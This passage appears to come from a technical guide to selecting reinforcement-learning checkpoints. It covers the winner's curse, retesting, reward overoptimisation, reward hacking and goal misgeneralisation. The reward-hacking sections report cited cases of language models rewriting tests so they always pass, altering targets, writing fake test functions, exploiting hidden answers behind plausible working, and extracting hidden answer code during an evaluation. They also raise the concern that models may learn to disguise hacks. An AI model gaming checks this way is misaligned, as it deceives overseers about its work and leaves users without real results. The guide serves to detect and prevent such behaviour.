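None of these rules beat plain keep-if-better over whole runs. With 16 tasks, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points lower on average and select-then-confirm 1.6 points lower, though both differences could be due to chance. The significance test did much worse on question sorting, losing 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. With so few tasks, a strict test rejects real improvements along with false ones. Plain keep-if-better may also be stricter than it looks, because a current version that scored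 well by luck is hard to beat. Hu and Tang suggest this explanation but did not isolate the effect.

A separate check on the reported gain did work. It compared the scores of the first instruction and a late one on 64 tasks that had never been used for selection. This added about a tenth to the cost of a run with 16 selection tasks, removed the average bias, and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Measuring a gain of only a few points would take several hundred tasks.

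The exact figures won't carry over to checkpoints. Ordinary training doesn't restart from the best checkpoint after each evaluation, although population-based training does something similar. Successive checkpoints also often improve, whereas most of the rewrites did harm. But the best checkpoint's score is inflated for the same reason, including the reward that some libraries put in its filename.

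Tian and colleagues had much less inflation in a similar loop, which edited the code and instructions around a language model. Their score on 48 selection tasks varied by about 0.023 between repeats, so they averaged four repeats for each candidate. After accepting a change, they measured the new version again and used the fresh score as the one to beat. They kept 72 other tasks for reporting only. The smaller of their two main models gained 0.143 on the selection tasks and 0.133 on the reporting tasks, and the larger one gained 0.056 and 0.119. Measuring the accepted version again is also easy to do when choosing checkpoints, and it prevents one lucky evaluation from blocking every later candidate.

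### What happens when finalists are tested again

Because of the winner's curse, finalists should do worse, on average, on a retest. In Metoyer (2026), *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, half of the finalists did. The candidates were extra rewards that encourage an agent to explore a small grid world, for example rewards for seeing something new or picking up an object. To score each candidate, Metoyer trained agents with it on two tasks, using three random seeds per task, and averaged their success rates over the course of training.

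Two search methods tried 120 candidates each. CMA-ES used the scores so far to choose new candidates, and the other method drew them at random. Metoyer then trained new agents with the top three candidates from each method, using ten fresh seeds per task.

| Search method | Score in the search | Score on fresh seeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
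| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random search | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random search | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random search | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

The retest reversed the order of the two methods. The best CMA-ES candidate led by almost 0.1 in the search, but on fresh seeds all three random-search finalists scored higher than all three from CMA-ES. The drops in score fit the winner's curse, as Metoyer suggests, while the increases show that a single retest can also raise a score. The two groups also ran on different seeds, both in the search and in the retest. If random search had unlucky seeds the first time or easy ones the second, its finalists' scores would rise for reasons unrelated to their quality. Giving all six finalists the same fresh seeds would have ruled out part of this explanation.

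Metoyer also used the retest scores to select one winner from each method, so the final evaluation used another 20 seeds for each task. In that evaluation, the two winners showed no clear difference on the tasks from the search.

### A procedure for choosing and reporting

The following steps find a good checkpoint with a moderate number of episodes and produce a score that is safe to report. The numbers are for 20 candidates with a standard deviation of about 30.

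1. Decide in advance which checkpoints are candidates, how many episodes each round will have and how many finalists there will be. Include the last checkpoint.
2. Run a cheap first round, for example 20 episodes per candidate, with the same 20 starting states for everyone. The standard error is 6.7, which is enough to drop the clearly bad ones.
3. Keep several finalists, for example the best four. If the fifth is only a point behind the fourth, keep it as well.
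4. Run 200 fresh episodes for each finalist. Use new starting states, again the same for all of them, because a checkpoint may have reached the final round by suiting the old ones. The standard error is now 2.1.
5. Choose the finalist with the highest mean. If the best two are too close to separate, either run more episodes for both or choose on other grounds, such as how badly their worst episodes go.
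6. Run another 200 episodes with the chosen checkpoint alone, and report their mean with a confidence interval.

This takes 400 + 800 + 200 = 1,400 episodes, fewer than the 2,000 needed to run 100 for every candidate. Step 6 is the easiest to skip. With only four finalists, the winner's score from step 4 would be only about 2 points too high, even if all four were equally good. Reporting the first-round score instead could overstate the result by 12 points.

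In step 5, you can reasonably rank the finalists by all their episodes, including those from the first round, as long as the reported score comes from step 6. That score stays unbiased only if the choice is final. If you dislike the result and switch to the runner-up, you have used the step 6 episodes for selection and need new ones for the report.

Patterson and colleagues discuss a similar two-stage method for choosing hyperparameters. They point out that it throws away the first-stage data when reporting and can give a false sense of certainty. A narrow interval around the chosen candidate's score shows how good that candidate is, but the first stage may have dropped a better one, so the score tends to underestimate what the best candidate could achieve.

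Their alternative is to resample every candidate's measurements many times, pick the winner each time, and report the average and spread of the winning scores. This shows how uncertain the choice is. The share of resamples that each checkpoint wins is especially informative. If the chosen checkpoint wins only 40 percent of them, the choice is very uncertain. But the average winning score is not safe to report, because taking the maximum of resampled means selects for luck a second time. That average is therefore at least as high as the original winner's inflated score.

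### One checkpoint or a whole algorithm

Running more episodes gives a more precise estimate of how good one checkpoint is, but little information about how good the next training run will be, because that run will start from different random weights and see different data. Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to a single rat and an algorithm to its species. Running one rat through a maze a thousand times reveals a lot about that rat, but not how much rats differ.

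Suppose runs of the same algorithm differ in their final expected reward with a standard deviation of 20, and episodes of any one policy with a standard deviation of 30. For m runs with n episodes each, the standard error of the algorithm's average performance is

√(20²/m + 30²/(m × n))

One training run evaluated for 1,000 episodes estimates the algorithm's mean score with a standard error of 20, even though that checkpoint's own mean is accurate to within about 1 point. Ten runs evaluated for 100 episodes each use the same total number of episodes and give a standard error of 6.4. Training the extra runs takes far more compute than running the episodes, which is why papers so often include too few runs.

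Results can also be skewed across training runs. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with the same algorithm on Mountain Car, a simple task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Most agents finished with a return of about −450, a smaller group finished with about −250, and the average was about −425. Someone who trained only one agent would probably get about −450 and might get about −250, but couldn't tell from either result that the other group existed. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and say that even 30 may not be enough when the results are very skewed.

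Published error ranges don't always include variation between training runs. *Credit Where It Matters* reports that its method solved 25.2 ± 1.0 percent of tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, against 11.1 ± 0.3 for a standard method, with the smaller of its two models and one set of training data. The ranges are standard deviations over three evaluations of the same checkpoint, and the paper notes that measuring variation between trained policies would require separate training runs. The 14-point lead is far too large to be measurement noise, but some of it could come from a good training run of one method or a bad run of the other. The new method also led in all four combinations of model and training data, so a lucky run is less likely to explain the whole lead, but these results don't show how much the lead would vary if training were repeated.

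Someone who only needs a good agent can train five times with different seeds and keep the best checkpoint from all five runs. The procedure above still applies, with more candidates. That checkpoint should not be presented as the algorithm's typical result, because most people who train once will get something worse. A fair comparison of algorithms puts every run through the same selection procedure, tests each selected checkpoint on fresh episodes, and averages those scores over all of an algorithm's runs.

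## When the highest reward comes from reward hacking

Testing checkpoints on fresh episodes usually reveals whether the top one ranked first by luck, but a checkpoint that ranked first by reward hacking will keep its lead because it hacks the reward in those episodes too.

Suppose the pass rates in the coding example, 65 percent for checkpoint 400 and 62 percent for checkpoint 500, are the long-run rates, and that checkpoint 400 gets 6 of its 65 points from code that detects the tests. It really solves only 59 percent of the tasks, so checkpoint 500 is better. With 150 episodes each, checkpoint 400 still scores higher about 70 percent of the time. With 2,000 episodes each, this rises to about 98 percent, so the extra episodes make choosing the wrong checkpoint nearly certain.

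### Noise and exploitable flaws

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes two ways a proxy reward can be wrong. In the harmless case, the proxy equals the true reward plus independent random error. If the true reward and the error are both normally distributed, the top candidate's lead is exaggerated, as in the winner's curse, but the candidate with the highest proxy reward is still the best guess for the highest true reward.

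In the harmful case, the proxy is accurate for ordinary behaviour but not for unusual behaviour. Suppose a reward model is trained on data in which longer answers are always better. It learns to reward length, and training then pushes the policy towards answers far longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps. The error grows with the score, so the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward can be one of the worst.

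Selecting the checkpoint with the highest reward makes it more likely that the selected checkpoint is a reward hacker. Suppose 17 of 20 checkpoints pass between 55 and 65 percent of their tests without hacking, while the other three have learned a hack and pass over 70 percent. A random pick gets a hacking checkpoint 15 percent of the time, while picking the highest pass rate gets one almost every time.

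Selecting for a high proxy reward can lower the true reward even without training. Gao and colleagues also studied best-of-n sampling, in which a fixed model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. As n grew, the true reward of the chosen answers rose at first and later fell.

### The overoptimisation curve

Overoptimisation means improving the proxy reward past the point where the true reward stops rising. Measuring it requires the true reward at many points in training, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth of the comparisons for checking, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then trained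 a language model with PPO on a proxy's scores and tracked the gold model's scores for its answers.

They plotted the result against the policy's distance from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence:

KL = E[log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

Here y is an answer written by the current policy π, and π₀ is the starting model. The KL divergence is 0 if the two are identical. If the current policy's answers are typically about 55 times as likely under π as under π₀, it is about log 55 = 4. With d = √KL as the distance, the true reward followed

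R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. Setting the slope, α − β − β log d, to zero puts the peak at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.3, the peak is at d = e^2.33, or about 10.3. For simplicity, the table assumes that the proxy reward equals d. In the experiments, the proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, though Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted it well.

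| Distance d | KL divergence | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 15 | 225 | 15 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 400 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 784 | 28 | 0.0 |

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward here gives a policy no better than the starting model. But a selection rule doesn't have to find the exact peak in true reward, because any checkpoint between about d = 6 and d = 15 has at least about 90 percent of the best true reward.

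Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, while α stayed almost the same. If β falls from 0.3 to 0.25, the best stopping point in the example moves from a distance of 10.3 to 20.1, and the true reward there rises from 3.1 to 5.0. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same distance, though Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

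### KL divergence as a stopping signal

Tracking the KL divergence takes little compute, because the program only has to run the starting model over answers it already has. A pilot run with a trusted measure can show the KL divergence at which the true reward peaks. In later runs with the same reward model and algorithm, checkpoints far beyond that value are suspect even if their reward is still climbing.

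A KL divergence threshold found with one optimisation method doesn't apply to others. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the true reward and to overoptimise. The KL divergence can also rise harmlessly when a policy changes in ways unrelated to the reward, such as its style. A small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while barely raising the KL divergence, so a hack that needs one extra line of code might not show up.

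Many training programs lower the reward by a penalty for KL divergence from the initial policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping early. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same true reward, but those trained with it had higher proxy reward, which made the proxy more misleading. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

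*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It measures true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those in the data set. The same formula fitted these results, with about half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Discouraging long answers did not remove the decline in true reward.

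The effect of the amount of preference data is less settled. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but the pattern was less regular than for model size, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats this as an open question. Gao and colleagues also used a gold model in place of people, so their curves don't show any difference between its scores and what people want.

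### Stopping rules with a guarantee

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested whether the same rise and fall occurs outside language models. They generated small Markov decision processes, which are tasks with a set of situations, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for what each action leads to in each situation. For each task, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make proxies. They then computed policies that optimized each proxy more and more strongly. In 19.3 percent of experiments, the true reward ended below its peak. That percentage depends on how they generated the tasks and rewards, so it is not an estimate for real projects.

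They explain this geometrically, representing each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. Every reward function rises fastest in one direction, and the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's measures how much they disagree. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction until it reaches the boundary of what any policy can do. The point then has to turn and follow the boundary, and moving in this new direction may lower the true reward.

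This gives a stopping rule. Suppose the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, and the next step of training makes an angle φ with the proxy. If θ + φ is more than 90 degrees, some possible true reward would fall. The rule is to stop as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector)

With a vector of length 1 and θ = 30 degrees, the threshold is 0.5. If successive steps gain 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 per unit of distance, training should stop before the third, because that step makes an angle of about 66 degrees with the proxy, and 66 + 30 is more than 90.

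The rule prevented the decline in every experiment. It is very cautious, because it stops training when any of the possible true rewards would fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. On average, this lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee doesn't hold if the real angle is larger than θ. Nobody can list these frequencies exactly for a large language model either. In practice, a long stretch of training is risky when behaviour changes a lot but the proxy reward rises only slightly.

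Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a trusted reference policy instead of an angle. They assume a known correlation r between proxy and true rewards in the situations that the reference policy visits. The true improvement over the reference is then at least

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

where g is the improvement in proxy reward per step and χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their visits. Rewards are in standard deviations. With r = 0.8, a checkpoint with g = 1 and χ² = 2 has a guaranteed improvement of 0.2. Another with g = 1.5 and χ² = 10 has a higher proxy reward, but its true reward could be as much as 0.47 below the reference. The bound fails if the policy enters situations that the reference never visits, and hacks often do exactly that.

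### Logging proxy and true reward together

In some environments the true reward is easy to compute, so researchers can track it alongside the training reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adds false rewards to simulated robot tasks. In one task, a robot arm is supposed to reach a target, but it gets a one-time bonus of 50 if it stays in a small region for 15 consecutive frames. In three such tasks and four grid worlds, standard agents learned to collect the false rewards at the expense of the real task.

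In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a similar testbed for language models. The model gets a few numbers and has to combine them with arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file and can edit a second file, which contains the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem. An episode counts as hacked if the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0.

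In one problem, the goal was to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. A model with 3 billion parameters failed to find a solution, changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote the test so that it always passed.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning on the proxy alone, and only two learned to hack. When they first trained the other models on about 15,600 example solutions from a stronger model, 1.2 percent of which were hacks, several more learned to hack during reinforcement learning. In the final evaluation, the 7-billion-parameter model hacked 96 percent of problems when it always chose its most likely next token, and 85 percent when it sampled at random. One 8-billion-parameter model from another family almost never hacked.

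When hacking began, the true reward levelled off in two models and dropped in two others because they abandoned correct solutions they had been able to find. Choosing a checkpoint by proxy reward is harmful in both cases, but an earlier checkpoint recovers much more true reward when the true reward has dropped.

The hacking also spread to other tasks. Before this training, 3 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, were hacks. Afterwards, 38 percent were. A language model judged which solutions were hacks, with humans checking it, so these figures are less exact than those from the arithmetic game.

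### When hacking takes over

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) show in *SimHack* that hacking doesn't always begin around the same update, so the selection rule can't simply ignore checkpoints after a fixed point. They trained models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters to solve programming problems, in 325 runs covering 33 combinations of starting model, problem order and training settings.

In the main set-up, the prompt says that a function called `run_tests` will check the solution, but doesn't show the function. The model can write its own version that accepts any solution. Code that compiles earns 0.5, and passing either the real tests or the model's own earns another 3. A hack and a real solution both earn 3.5, so you can't tell them apart from the reward curve.

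Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first update at which at least half of the episodes are hacks. Onset varied widely between recipes, even with the same starting model. A starting model that hacked more often did not always reach onset sooner. More attempts per problem could make onset earlier, probably because they gave the model more chances to discover a rare hack.

Repeated runs of one recipe also differed. Deng and colleagues ran eight recipes ten times each and used five runs to predict the median onset of the other five. The prediction was off by 23.5 percent on average. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, reduced the error to 11.3 percent without training the target recipe. The simulator is useful for choosing a recipe, but it only covers new recipes with the same pool of problems. Its error is also still too large for choosing a checkpoint,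 so every run needs its own check.

Half is also a late threshold for choosing a checkpoint, because almost half of the episodes may already be hacks just before onset. The first clear rise in hacking is a better threshold because it comes earlier.

### How to score a hacked episode

Evaluators who find reward hacks must still decide how to count them. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

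| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

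How hacks are counted can also reverse the ranking of two checkpoints. Suppose checkpoint A solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly and fails the rest, while checkpoint B solves 50 honestly, hacks 25 and fails 25. If hacks count as failures, A wins by 60 percent to 50. If they count as successes, B wins by 75 percent to 60. B also wins if hacks are left out, because it solves 50 of the remaining 75 tasks, or 67 percent.

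Counting hacks as failures is the right default for choosing a checkpoint, because a hacked task leaves the user without a solution. This score may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without hacking. The number of hacks should appear next to the score, because hacks cause users different problems than other failures do.

### Finding a checkpoint from before the hacking

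The main tool is a small trusted measure, such as hidden tests that the agent can't edit or careful human review. It is best to prepare this measure before training and apply it to the same episodes that supply the proxy reward, because using the same episodes makes the gap between the two measures much less noisy. If 10 percent of 200 episodes pass only the proxy, and the rest get the same result on both measures, the standard error of the gap is about 2 percentage points. It would be about 5 points if the two measures came from separate sets of 200 episodes, with scores near 50 percent.

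Khalifa and colleagues point out that code can pass the visible tests and fail hidden ones because of an ordinary bug, so a gap between the two pass rates doesn't prove hacking. But a gap that grows from checkpoint to checkpoint is a good reason to read transcripts, the records of what the agent did.

The episodes with the highest reward should be read first, since hacks are concentrated there. If rewards are only 0 or 1, it is sensible to look at successes on tasks that earlier checkpoints never solved. The stronger model that supplied the examples for Countdown-Code, for instance, sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a correct solution. If 5 percent of the successes are hacks, a random sample of 20 successes has a 64 percent chance of including at least one hack.

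Reading has limits. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, hid the correct answers to maths problems in the prompts, disguised as problem numbers. The trained model used them while writing working that looked plausible. A large language model that read the working did poorly on early checkpoints, with an F1 score of at most 43 percent. (F1 combines missed hacks and false alarms, and 100 percent is perfect.)

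Changing the hint works better than reading the model's output. Wang and colleagues replaced the hidden answer with a wrong one. If the model's answer then became wrong too, it had relied on the hint. This test requires knowing where the loophole is, but their own detector works without that knowledge. It compares the weight changes that different answers would cause and sorts the answers into two groups, and a reviewer then inspects only 16 from each. The detector reached F1 scores of around 80 percent on logic and programming tasks, but got worse on maths once hacks made up over 90 percent of the answers.

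For hacks that require editing a file, a program can compare the files before and after each episode. Once there is a way to detect hacks, the next step is to count them at every checkpoint. An invented run might look like this, in percent of episodes:

| Checkpoint | Passes the tests | Hacked | Honestly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| 300 | 60 | 1 | 59 |
| 400 | 68 | 9 | 59 |
| 500 | 80 | 38 | 42 |
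| 600 | 93 | 88 | 5 |

The usual rule selects checkpoint 600, which solves almost no tasks. By Deng and colleagues' definition, reward hacking begins after checkpoint 500, but checkpoint 500 is already much worse than 300. Checkpoints 300 and 400 solve the same share of tasks, and 300 is the better choice because it rarely hacks the reward. Any other saved checkpoints between 200 and 400 are also worth examining more closely.

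A trusted measure based on 100 human reviews has a standard error of up to 5 points, so it can't rank similar checkpoints, but it can rule out those that score clearly lower. Ordinary episode reward can then rank the rest, using as many episodes as necessary. Anyone who continues training from checkpoint 300 should close the loophole first, or the policy will probably learn to exploit it again.

### Why not train on the trusted measure?

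Sometimes a measure good enough to choose the checkpoint should also be the reward. In Countdown-Code, a program can check the expression against the original problem with very little compute, and anyone who only wanted a good solver would train on that check. If the trusted measure is a set of hidden tests that run in seconds, it usually makes sense to add them to the reward too.

The simplest reason not to review every episode is the time it would take. Deng and colleagues' runs average about 59,000 episodes. At ten minutes per human review, reviewing every episode of one run would take almost 10,000 hours, while reviewing 100 episodes from each of six candidate checkpoints would take 100 hours.

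The other reason is that the trusted measure also has flaws. Reviewers miss bugs, and hidden tests cover only some cases. Thousands of updates would push the policy towards whatever the measure fails to catch, while choosing once among six checkpoints would do so far less. Deng and colleagues warn that putting a hack detector into the reward can teach a model to disguise its hacks. METR similarly worries that fewer visible signs of misbehaviour in future models could mean they have learned to avoid detection. Once a measure is part of the reward, it is also no longer an independent check on the result.

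Khalifa and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever an episode was a hack. This kept hacking below 20 percent while the true reward continued to improve. The penalty required only a check for edited files, not the correct answer to every problem. Removing the hacks from the example solutions before reinforcement learning nearly eliminated hacking and gave a true reward of about 0.78, the highest of any method they tried. Strict instructions not to cheat also suppressed hacking, but the true reward fell to zero.

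Those results come from a task in which every hack leaves an edited file, so the detector could not miss one. With a less reliable detector, the penalty might favour hacks that the detector misses. A reasonable compromise is to put quick, hard-to-game checks into the reward and choose the checkpoint using a different trusted measure, on tasks that training never uses.

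## When high reward does not carry over to new tasks

A checkpoint can score clearly higher than the others, without exploiting flaws in the reward, and still be the wrong one to keep, because it may have learned little beyond the training tasks. Running more episodes of those tasks can't reveal this, so the policy has to be tested on tasks that weren't used in training.

### The generalisation gap

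The generalisation gap is a policy's mean reward on its training tasks minus its mean reward on unseen tasks. Suppose two checkpoints of a game agent have these scores:

| Checkpoint | Training levels | New levels | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 | 35 |
| B | 90 | 75 | 15 |

Under the usual rule, A is the checkpoint to keep, but anyone who wants to use the agent on new levels should keep B. Checkpoints should be chosen by their score on new levels, not by the gap between their two scores. A third checkpoint that scored 50 on both kinds of level would have no gap but would be worse than either A or B. The gap is still useful for diagnosis. A large gap suggests that the training tasks lack variety, while a low score on both kinds of level means that the policy hasn't learned enough yet.

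The scores on the training tasks and the new tasks should both come from the frozen checkpoint. Exploration usually lowers the score logged during training, so using that score would make the gap between the two look smaller than it is.

Testing on unseen data is routine in most of machine learning, but reinforcement learning adopted the practice late, partly because its best-known benchmarks were single games, and researchers trained and tested agents on the same game. Patterson and colleagues still describe the division into training and test data in reinforcement learning as "either different or non-existent".

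### Memorised levels

In 2018 several groups measured how much agents memorise. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated mazes. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) reports that Zhang's group found that agents have a high capacity to memorise particular mazes, and that common precautions, such as random starts, often fail to prevent this.

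*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested memorisation by multiplying some of the rewards by random numbers between −1 and 1. With a single training seed, the agent learned the random rewards. With 100 seeds, there was too much to memorise, so the agent learned the real reward instead, and its performance collapsed only when all the rewards were random. An agent trained on few tasks can therefore earn high reward for behaviour unrelated to the task.

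Cobbe and colleagues measured how many training levels an agent needs to do well on unseen ones. They built CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the agent, and the coin is the only reward. A program generates each level from a seed, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. They trained agents for 256 million steps each, either on a fixed set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on a new level every episode. Each agent then played 10,000 episodes on training levels and 10,000 on unseen ones. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five repetitions, for a small network and for the deeper one from IMPALA.

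| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, unseen | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Among the small networks, the agent with the highest training score did worst on unseen levels. With 500 training levels, the two networks differed by 1.3 points in training but by almost 10 on unseen levels. These are final agents from separate runs. Checkpoints from a single run share a training set, so reversals among them may be milder. Still, the table shows that a training score near 100 can be a poor guide to performance on unseen levels.

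The number of training levels an agent needs to generalise depends on the game. Agents trained on 1,000 random mazes solved 92 percent of them and 68 percent of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 mazes. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on them and 2.2 on new ones. The training score fell to 10.4 with 1,600 levels, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. Training reward can therefore rise or fall as generalisation improves.

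When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels, several changes to training, including masking random patches of the screen, narrowed the gap between reward on those levels and reward on new ones. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped most, although learning took longer. A run with more exploration can therefore look worse in the log but produce a better policy for new levels.

If every training episode uses a new task, memorising individual tasks doesn't increase reward, and the reward curve measures performance on unseen tasks of the same kind. Many language-model runs don't meet this condition because they go through a few thousand problems several times and sample several answers to each.

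### Capable agents with the wrong goal

An agent that fails on new levels may have lost its skill there, so that it runs into obstacles or gets stuck, or it may play well but pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the second failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but earns little reward because it acts as if it were optimising a different reward from the one it trained on.

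In their main experiment, they trained agents on varied CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. This happened consistently across training seeds, so keeping a different run would not have helped.

The coin is at the end of every training level, so an agent that pursues the coin earns the same reward in every episode as one that heads for the end. The updates are also the same, so nothing in training pushes the policy from one goal towards the other. Which goal it learns depends on which the network picks up more easily. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal instead of the intended one if the substitute relies on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback.

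Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when just 2 percent of training levels had randomly placed coins. Training reward would still be a poor way to find the checkpoint with the right goal. Suppose a policy that ignores the coin touches a misplaced one by accident 55 percent of the time. If 2 percent of levels have misplaced coins, the policy misses the coin, and so the reward, in only 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.9 percent of episodes. If another 2 percent of episodes fail for ordinary reasons, it would take over 2,000 episodes per checkpoint to reliably distinguish this policy from one that seeks the coin. On levels where every coin is misplaced, the two differ by about 45 percentage points, and 20 episodes per checkpoint would usually be enough.

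The accidental successes also make it easy to misread test scores as a sign that the agent has partly learned to seek the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the misplaced coin in 59.1 percent of levels, while a baseline that just moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.5 percent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava. A test for a suspected shortcut needs a baseline like this to show whether 59 percent is a good score.

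The critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward, would not have revealed the problem either. In Langosco and colleagues' agents, the critic predicted much higher reward near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to the prediction. The critic and the policy had also learned different goals. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's prediction typically peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran on through it in all 114 cases.

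Other experiments by the same group show how varied these substitutes can be:

- A mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Moving the cheese around within a small region near the corner did not cure this, and the agent relied on location until the region was quite large.
- An agent that had trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time. Training had never settled whether colour or shape mattered.
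- An agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests paid. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

Mean reward doesn't always reveal the third kind of failure, even on the new tasks. Collecting useless keys takes time but doesn't reduce undiscounted reward, as long as the agent opens every chest before the episode ends. Episode length or a few recordings of play would be better for detecting this failure.

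Ordinary episode reward is enough to expose goal misgeneralisation if the agent is tested on the right tasks. In CoinRun, for example, the reward is correct, and the agent scores badly on it once the coin is moved. Reward hacking can be harder to detect this way, because the reward itself is faulty and the policy may keep scoring well on new tasks.

### Training, selection and final test tasks

Researchers should train the policy on one set of tasks, rank its checkpoints on a separate selection set, and report the chosen checkpoint's score on a third set, the test set. They can also use the selection set to make other choices, such as training settings, but should use the test set only after making all of these choices.

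*Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* trains a language model to recreate pictures as TikZ, a language for drawing figures in documents. The paper's evaluation pictures all date from 2026 or later, which lowers the risk that the model had already seen them. The paper uses 150 of the 1,095 examples to choose the checkpoint and run other analyses, and the other 945 for the final results. The chosen checkpoint produced working code for 92.7 percent of the 945. At that success rate, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points with 945 examples and 2.1 with 150, so the final score is precise, but the checkpoint was chosen using fairly rough estimates. Someone who cares more about finding the best checkpoint than about publishing an exact score could use more of the examples for selection.

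Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, train language models to understand implied meaning. For example, a man who tells his wife that the shirt he wants to wear is creased may be asking her to iron it. The model writes its own training questions, and an untrained copy of it judges the answers. To choose a checkpoint, the researchers ran the question generator again and took 100 new questions from each of six categories, discarding any that also occurred in training. They saved a checkpoint after every update and tested each one on these 600 questions. They chose the checkpoint with the highest score, taking the later one in a tie, and reported results on four outside benchmarks. On the three that measure accuracy, the chosen checkpoints beat the original models by an average of 5.4 points for the smaller of the two main models and 5.5 for the larger.

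These gains show that the training carried over to questions from other sources. To tell whether the selection rule helped, we would also need to compare the chosen checkpoint with another, such as the last one, on the same benchmarks.

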